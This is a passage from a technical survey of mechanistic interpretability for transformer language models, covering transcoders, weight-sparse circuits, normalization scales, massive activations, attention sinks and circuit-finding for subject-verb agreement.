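If many neurons combine several functions, one could look for better units. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to imitate the MLP while keeping few of its units active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

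and train it to minimize

$$\lVert m - \hat{m}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The two terms of the transcoder's loss penalize prediction error and feature activity, much as in an SAE. But an SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation as well as describe a vector.

This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. Ignoring normalization, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $k$ in a later one is

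$$z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot e_k\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the first feature's output vector and $e_k$ is the second feature's input vector. If $d_i\cdot e_k$ is 0.5, the contribution is 2 when $z_i$ is 4, and zero when the first feature is inactive. The product $d_i\cdot e_k$ is the same for every text, so it says something about the model in general.

Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without reading the texts that activate it. Features in earlier layers for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years contributed to it, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activate it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

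One of the researchers judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. Of these, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features seemed interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method. Among the interpretable features, 16 SAE features and 6 transcoder features responded to a single token regardless of context.

The transcoder's error, $m-\hat{m}$, contains whatever it failed to learn. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the MLP in layer 10 of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next number should be above 37. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. But even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, because it raised the score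 of every year by about the same amount.

### Neurons in disguise

The advantage over neurons has become less clear since then. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked what transcoders add, using 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

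In one study, many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, with input and output vectors that both closely matched the neuron's. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The other features were much less stable across training runs. Two runs of a million-feature transcoder shared only about 22,000 features, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons.

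They also compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder. The two patterns of effects had a similarity of about 0.3. The features that copy neurons gave the same figure on their own, and all the other features together gave only about 0.05. So most of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP's local behaviour came from features the model already had as neurons.

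How neurons compare with transcoders depends on whether one wants to preserve the MLP's output or the model's predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the reduced MLP did badly at both reconstruction and prediction. After they trained a single matrix to correct its output, it preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was still much larger. A transcoder can therefore use much of its capacity for parts of the output that hardly affect predictions. The improved result came from the neurons and the trained matrix together, so it was not a test of neurons alone.

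Transcoders still find patterns that single neurons don't show, such as the two-word phrases. For "red", some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features. Their results mostly cover transcoders for single layers in models without mixture-of-experts layers, so they may not apply to other designs.

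Some transcoders let a feature in one layer write to all later layers, which keeps circuits small but can also make them misrepresent how the model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a small model whose circuit was known in advance. The transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its output was correct, but the resulting circuit left out the intermediate steps.

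### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can train a model whose parts are easier to understand, instead of analyzing a finished one. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

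With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream (called channels in the paper). This gives the stream a privileged basis too. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the usual argument that its coordinates are arbitrary no longer applies.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task while everything else stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

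One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP respond, and the block writes to two channels. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460.
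3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the value from there.
4. A positive value raises the logit of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a single quote.

The sign of a channel's value can matter as much as its size. For example, an observer who recorded only whether channel 460 was strongly active could not tell a large positive value from a large negative one.

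A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this is right, a long list should mislead the model, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full sparse model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error in the sparse model. Because the circuit predicted new mistakes in the full model, the evidence for it is much stronger than a plausible diagram alone.

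Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. The circuits for more complex tasks were also messier, and their nodes still served several purposes. In work they describe as preliminary, the researchers trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing a channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model chose. In a later note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computing terrible but values the certainty that the connections are sparse.

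### Interpretable but perhaps unfaithful

In February 2026, Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main result on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori argued that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the original model doesn't use:

- **A nonsense task.** The search looked for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".
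- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining values were large only at names.
- **Changed roles.** One node was negative for female names in the circuit, but in the original model it was positive for male names.
- **Wrong generalization.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them.

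The last result is the most serious because it shows that a circuit can match a model on one set of prompts while following a different rule. The nonsense task is less damaging on its own because it required a larger circuit than the real task did.

Drori's experiments differed from the original ones in an important way. Drori replaced the removed activations with zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism concerns the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. Gao and colleagues had already written that their test was imperfect and that a stricter one would be necessary. Their correct predictions about brackets came from the full model, so the criticism doesn't undermine that example.

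The online replies mostly accepted the criticism. One commenter, apparently from the original team, called the evidence of changed roles very clear but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had generally seen the opposite. Another explained how the search can wrongly discard nodes that matter. If two nodes contribute +3 and −3 to an answer, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would change the answer. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to put back, and passing a circuit only if it still worked under the worst choice.

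Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search. They remove a single MLP weight from the full model, record where its predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. For a good rule, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover at most 25%.

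| Model | Weights with a good rule, on the text used to write it | Reliably good on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The difference between the columns shows how easily a rule can fit the examples it came from, especially in ordinary models. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, and this result doesn't depend on the search that Drori criticized. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short rule that held reliably on new text.

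## Normalization scales, extreme activations and attention sinks

Attention heads and MLP blocks read a normalized copy of the residual stream, so the effect of anything in the stream depends on the number the model divides it by.

### What the model divides by

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

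Here $b$ is a second learned vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The RMSNorm of Llama models leaves out $\mu$ and $b$ and divides by the root mean square $r$ instead of $\sigma$. For the vector (3, 5, 4), with every weight in $g$ equal to 1 and $b$ equal to zero, LayerNorm computes a mean of 4 and a scale of 0.82, and returns (−1.22, 1.22, 0). RMSNorm computes a scale of 4.08 and returns (0.73, 1.22, 0.98). Scales recorded from the two kinds of model are therefore not comparable.

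A hook can record the mean (in LayerNorm models), the scale, and the normalized vector before or after multiplication by $g$. Llama 3.1 8B normalizes twice in each layer and once at the end, which gives 65 scales per token. Before multiplication by $g$, the normalized vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in this model, so it keeps the direction of the stream but not its length. Multiplying it by the recorded scale restores the original vector.

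Suppose an early head wrote (1, 0) into a stream that is now (3, 4). The scale is 3.54, and a later neuron with input weights (1, 0) gets 1/3.54 = 0.28 from the head's vector. If other blocks enlarge the stream to (6, 8), the scale doubles to 7.07 and the neuron gets only 0.14, even though the head's vector hasn't changed. To compare blocks in different layers, one should therefore divide the length of each block's output by the scale at the point where the next block reads it.

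### Freezing the scale

Direct logit attribution holds the scale at its recorded value so that the blocks' contributions add up, a practice called freezing. This ignores the effect that each contribution has on the scale. Suppose that removing a block's output $c$ from the final stream $x$ changes the scale from $r$ to $r'$. With $g$ absorbed into the unembedding vector $w$, the frozen estimate of the block's effect on a logit is $w \cdot c/r$, and the true effect differs from it by

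$$w\cdot(x-c)\left(\frac{1}{r}-\frac{1}{r'}\right)$$

This error is proportional to what the rest of the stream contributes to the logit. If that contribution is large, even a small change in the scale can matter.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the frozen estimate with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. On average, the error was 49% of the size of the true effect. They measured only the correct token's logit. Some of the error may be a shift common to all logits, which would not change the probabilities, so comparisons between two candidate tokens could be more accurate than this figure suggests.

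One can also freeze the model's other nonlinear steps. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, ran models on a text and then held three things at their computed values: the normalization scales, the attention weights and the SiLU outputs. The remaining operations are linear, so together they amount to one matrix per input token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the next word. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at 32-bit precision, this sum reproduced the model's own vector with a relative error of about one part in a million. Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most", and the strongest output directions of the matrices for this prompt corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "one".

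The matrices are valid only for the text that produced them. The gated neuron from the first section, for example, has a gate of 2 and a second factor of −3. Freezing SiLU(2) at 1.76 gives the correct activation of −5.3. If the neuron's input grows by 10%, the frozen version gives −5.8, but the real neuron gives −6.5. The matrices also can't show what the model would do if "bridge" were replaced with "road", because the attention weights, gates and scales would all change. Reproducing one output is a weak test, since infinitely many matrices turn a given input into a given output. Golden's are preferable because they follow the model's own operations.

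### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons act mostly by changing the final normalization scale. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found them by searching the last MLP of GPT-2 Small for neurons whose output vectors are long but barely favour any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they did nothing.

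A small example shows how these neurons can matter. Suppose the final stream is (2, 1, 2). After normalization, the logit of "Paris" is five times the first coordinate and the logit of "Rome" is five times the second. Neither logit uses the third. A neuron now adds 4 to the third coordinate:

| Final stream | Scale | Lead of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" over "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 1.73 | 2.89 | 95% |
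| (2, 1, 6) | 3.70 | 1.35 | 79% |

The neuron has lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale would give the neuron a contribution of exactly zero.

GPT-2 Small has directions like the third coordinate in this example. Its unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely into those. To measure how much of the neurons' effect depends on the scale, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the prediction error changed, once letting the scale change and once holding it fixed. The two results differed substantially for six confidence neurons, but not significantly for 100 random neurons. For some of the confidence neurons, the change in error with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the change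 when the scale could vary. Llama 2 7B and several other models had similar neurons.

The neurons seem to hedge the model's predictions, which limits the error when a high-probability prediction is wrong but slightly increases it when the prediction is right. After the token "Mes" in one text, GPT-2 wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high probability, and a confidence neuron kept the error from being even larger. The same neuron became more active during the second copy of a repeated 100-token passage, where the next token is easy to predict. Holding the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%.

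### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Because the scale complicates analysis, researchers have tried removing it from the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They worked through the normalization steps one at a time, because removing every scale at once would have ruined the model. At each step, they replaced the scale with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, and briefly trained the model to adjust before moving on to the next.

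The table gives the prediction error on held-out web text. The control models had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. The last column compares the models without LayerNorm against the best other version on a second, more varied collection of texts.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control | Gap on second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
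| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A gap of 0.067 means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 6% lower on average, for example 47% instead of 50%. Longer training did not close the gap. The researchers had filtered the second collection to remove texts containing tokens that the fine-tuning data lacked. On the unfiltered texts, the XL model without LayerNorm made such large errors on a few sequences that its average error rose to 130, although its median error was close to the original model's.

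Ordinary GPT-2 models use the LayerNorm scale, even though Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling once training is over. Their conclusion is right only about what a GPT-2 model needs. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest confidence neurons raised the prediction error. The same ablation had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86.

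Direct logit attribution is exact in the new models, but attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, was no more accurate than before. Its errors must therefore come mainly from other nonlinear steps.

### Extreme values in the middle layers

The scale varies most at a few tokens where a few coordinates of the stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These massive activations differ from the outlier dimensions described earlier, which are unusually large at most tokens.

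The size of the recorded extremes can depend on which tokens a study includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, although other researchers find massive activations in that model too. One possible explanation is that Llama models have their largest activations at a marker added to the start of every text, so a recording of the words alone would miss them.

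Sun and colleagues give the most complete account of how massive activations develop. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. The middle blocks contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the same coordinates, so the values stay almost constant. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

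| Model | Layers | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLPs 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLPs 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

The numbers are layers, counted from 1. In Llama 3 8B, the values disappear only in the MLP of layer 32, the last block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that the values appear in the MLP of layer 2 in a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the example model behaves the same way, nearly every recording of its stream at the affected tokens contains them.

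### How an MLP produces them

A gated MLP multiplies two readings of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. In Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the gate values of the affected tokens almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues show that each extreme coordinate $k$ of the output is then approximately

$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde{x})^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant set by the weights. All the extreme coordinates share nearly the same $s$. Suppose two coordinates have constants of 50 and −20. When $s\cdot\tilde{x}$ is 1, the MLP writes 50 and −20, and when it is 6, the MLP writes 1,800 and −720. This explains why the coordinates become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

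Mao and colleagues found a simpler trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the MLP's normalized input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens of the text, coordinate 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0. They then gave the MLP random inputs and swapped the largest value into different coordinates. Massive activations appeared when that value was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates that they tested. A single neuron wrote almost all of the extreme output. Five other models, with up to 32 billion weights, also had one triggering coordinate each, and in each model two or three neurons wrote the extreme output.

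Mao and colleagues also dispute the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Of their six models, it held approximately only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, SiLU's input and output had a cosine similarity of only 0.23. But Sun and colleagues had limited their detailed account to Llama 2 7B and had said that the details differ in other models. The two explanations are also quite similar, because when one input coordinate is very large, SiLU passes the positive gate values almost unchanged and removes the negative ones, so the output still grows with the square of that coordinate.

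The normalization before the MLP also contributes to extreme activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, the normalization's learned weights $g$ enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. They conclude that the MLP is the main cause of the extreme activations and that the normalization regulates their size.

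### Why the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. Apart from normalization, the attention block then applies the same matrix to the token's vector in every text. According to Sun and colleagues, this steers the vector towards the direction $s$. When they placed each vocabulary entry of Llama 3 8B at the first position, 99.8% of the entries developed massive activations, but entries rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations, because at these tokens many heads in early layers attend mostly to the token itself.

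The start marker also attracts attention when it is not in the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped it with the token at position 16 in Llama 2 7B and measured how strongly heads attended to each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score at position 16 rose from 0.0001 to 0.76, while the score at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, fell only from 0.93 to 0.92.

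### How a near-constant vector becomes a sink

A token that attracts much of a head's attention whatever it means is called an attention sink. In most models it is also a token with massive activations. Normalization connects the two. Suppose the stream has four coordinates, and two tokens have the same extreme values in the first two:

| Token | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
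| Start marker | (1000, −500, 2, −1) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.004, −0.002) |
| Full stop | (1000, −500, −3, 4) | (1.79, −0.89, −0.005, 0.007) |

The last two coordinates are quite different before normalization and almost zero afterwards, so every block that reads these tokens receives nearly the same vector. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Qwen3 4B also stays nearly the same across different inputs and across the layers that follow.

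A head computes the token's key from this near-constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, most queries match it better than they match ordinary keys. If the sink has a score of 8 and each of 50 other tokens has a score of 3, the sink gets 75% of the attention. In other heads, queries lie closer to the ordinary keys and no sink forms.

To test whether this route is necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how common strong sinks are among the heads.

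| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

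The second and third rows show that models can have sinks without massive activations. The last row has the largest activations but few sinks. Sun and colleagues therefore regard the usual combination of the two as a by-product of normalizing before each block. They think training makes use of this combination but does not require it.

### What sinks are for

When a head has nothing useful to contribute, it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is short, which keeps its output small. BERT's heads seem to do this with the separator token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts this explanation with another, that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. Both explanations predict the same heavy attention, so an attention map cannot be used to distinguish them.

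The experiment with gates supports the first explanation. A gate lets a head produce no output without a sink, and sinks became rare in models with gates. Fixed gates, which did not depend on the current vector, still left the sink ratio above 40%. If sinks stored information, a gate would be a poor substitute for them. The result for late positions suggests a more specific use. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help heads to concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant ones, and that heads learn to do this mainly from predictions made with little preceding text.

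Models trained with sinks depend on them. When software saves memory by keeping only the most recent keys and values, prediction error rises sharply as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache. Also keeping the keys and values of the first four tokens restores normal performance.

### Removing the extreme values from trained models

Training a new model shows what is possible without massive activations, but not whether the sinks in an existing model depend on them. Mao and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting the triggering coordinate at the first token, just before the MLP that produces the extreme values. Changing it from its usual 8.8 to −7.5 or less eliminated the massive activations and reduced the next layer's average attention to the first token from 0.89 to 0.46. Some of the remaining attention is unavoidable, because the first token must attend to itself and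 the next few have little else to attend to. In a ten-token text, uniform attention would give the first token an average of 0.29.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared three models. Li fixed the three most extreme coordinates at zero or at their median, at every token and after every layer:

| Model | Attention to the first token | Prediction error |
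|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |

The sink depends on these coordinates in Llama but survives without them in GPT-2 and Pythia, although fixing them makes all three models lose most of their ability to predict text. Fixing random coordinates instead raised the error by at most 0.18. Li attributes the difference between models to Llama's use of RMSNorm and of rotary position embedding on all query and key coordinates. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training data. The test used only eight sequences, and such a large intervention could have effects unrelated to sinks.

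The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm support Li's result for GPT-2. The first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the version without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. Yet the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. GPT-2's position vectors may let heads identify the first token without extreme values.

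In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Vemula trained small models with two streams, a scratch stream that blocks could overwrite and an answer stream that they could only add to. The models computed their logits from the answer stream alone. If massive activations came from using one stream for both purposes, the answer stream should have had no extreme values.

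The answer stream did have some massive activations. In a model with 290 million weights, its largest coordinate was typically 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model. At the first token, the largest coordinate was 3.4 times its average across tokens, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on adding to the answer stream raised this ratio from 3.4 to 4.7. Vemula concludes that massive activations probably have a function, since they return wherever the model reads its answer.

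This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each addition to the answer stream is a copy of the scratch stream passed through a transformation that starts out as the identity. The extreme coordinate was the same in both streams, so the model may have copied it from the scratch stream. A ratio of 7 is also far below the hundreds or thousands seen in large models. A standard model with normalized queries and keys had a ratio of 6.8, with no concentration at the first token, and predicted text about equally well. Vemula trained each design only once at each size.

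### Handling a few dominant tokens and coordinates

A few extreme values can dominate almost any summary of the residual stream. Suppose the first of ten tokens has a vector of length 3,600 and the other nine have vectors of length 400. The mean length is 720, which is far from every vector's length, while the median is 400. Analysts should therefore report medians or report the first token separately.

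Averaging the vectors of a text is even riskier. Suppose the ordinary tokens average (1, 2) in one text and (1, −2) in another, with nine such tokens in each. The two averages have a cosine similarity of −0.6. If each text also has a first token with the vector (1000, 0), including it in the averages raises their similarity to 0.999. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of concepts. The similarity was close to 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, even random ones, until the first position was excluded.

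Leaving out the first token is not always enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variance in recorded activations lies along a single direction:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |

In GPT-2 the first token accounted for nearly all of the dominance, but in Pythia other tokens showed it too, so it is worth checking the variance again after excluding any tokens, and looking at full stops and line breaks as well as the first position. Instead of excluding tokens, analysts can subtract the dominant direction from the recordings. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared 4% of their top 50 features before this subtraction and 86% after it.

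Cosine similarity has a related problem even at ordinary tokens, because a few outlier dimensions can determine most of the result. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that the average vector of a model with strong massive activations is concentrated on the same few coordinates. Subtracting an average that includes the first token could therefore distort the vectors of all other tokens. Computing the average from ordinary tokens only is safer. One can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, but this gives less weight to coordinates that may matter a great deal to the next block.

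Deleting the sink from an attention map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can make a nearly inactive head look active. Suppose a head gives 0.97 to the start marker, 0.02 to "France" and 0.01 to "of". After rescaling, "France" gets 0.67, and the head appears to retrieve the country. Keeping the sink in the map as a separate column avoids this. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, also shows how little the sink usually contributes.

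All these corrections apply to the recordings, not to the running model. Li's models could barely predict text when the extreme coordinates were removed as they ran. The attention sink can be useful in experiments on a running model. Stolfo and colleagues switched off induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, which such heads often do anyway when they have nothing to copy. Switching off one induction head in GPT-2 Small this way clearly reduced the activation of the confidence neuron that responds to repeated text.

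## The same task read at different points

Researchers who record only one quantity usually choose the residual stream. Khatri calls it the standard place for probes, and the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) read it too. It is also the most common place to change a model's behaviour during a run. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), this is because information from all the blocks passes through it, although a change there can affect many later computations. Several recent studies have measured more than one point on the same task, and in most of them another point did better than the residual stream.

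### The smallest circuit for subject-verb agreement

After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns of this kind to find out how few recorded numbers account for the difference in probability in Llama 3.1 8B. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The parent" and "The parents".

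A circuit here is a set of units at particular tokens, for example one neuron at "parents". To test a circuit $C$, the researchers let its units vary normally and fixed all other units of the same kind at their averages. They then measured $m$, the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and calculated two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

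$M$ is the whole model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average, and $\bar{C}$ is the model with only the circuit's units set to their averages. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model and 0.5 with every unit averaged. If the circuit reaches 3.65 by itself, its faithfulness is $(3.65 - 0.5)/(4 - 0.5) = 0.9$. If the rest of the model reaches 0.85 without the circuit, completeness is $(0.85 - 0.5)/(4 - 0.5) = 0.1$. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better.

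The researchers built circuits from single coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the neuron activations, and from SAE features of the first three. To choose the units, they estimated how much each one contributes to $m$. Their first method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in ten steps from its value in one sentence of a pair to its value in the other, and averages the gradient of $m$ over those steps. With this method, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, and circuits built from SAE features were somewhat smaller still.

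The factor of 100 comes from the choice of coordinates. It cannot come from extra information about the text, because the MLP output is the neuron activations multiplied by a fixed matrix. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and its output vector is (1, 1, 1, 1). The MLP output then changes from (0, 0, 0, 0) for a singular subject to (2, 2, 2, 2) for a plural one, so a circuit made of MLP output coordinates needs all four, while a circuit made of neurons needs only this one. In Llama, the estimated contributions of neurons varied more than those of other coordinates and had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for most of the effect.

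Relevance patching (RelP), a better way of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap to SAE features. It freezes the normalization scales, the attention weights and SiLU's multiplying factor, so it needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. Even with these frozen, a gated neuron is still a product of two readings of the stream, so multiplying its gradient by the input counts the product twice. For example, if an input of 1 gives readings of 2 and 3, their product is 6, but it grows with the square of the input, so the gradient times the input is 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such product so that the contributions add up correctly.

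*RelP* (2025), which developed the method independently, found that it predicts the results of activation patching better than an ordinary gradient estimate does, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But on a benchmark that uses whole heads and MLP blocks as units, Arora and colleagues' version had the same average error as a simpler gradient method.

With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands at every position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models. They kept their advantage when the researchers searched without sentence pairs or replaced activations with zero instead of averages.

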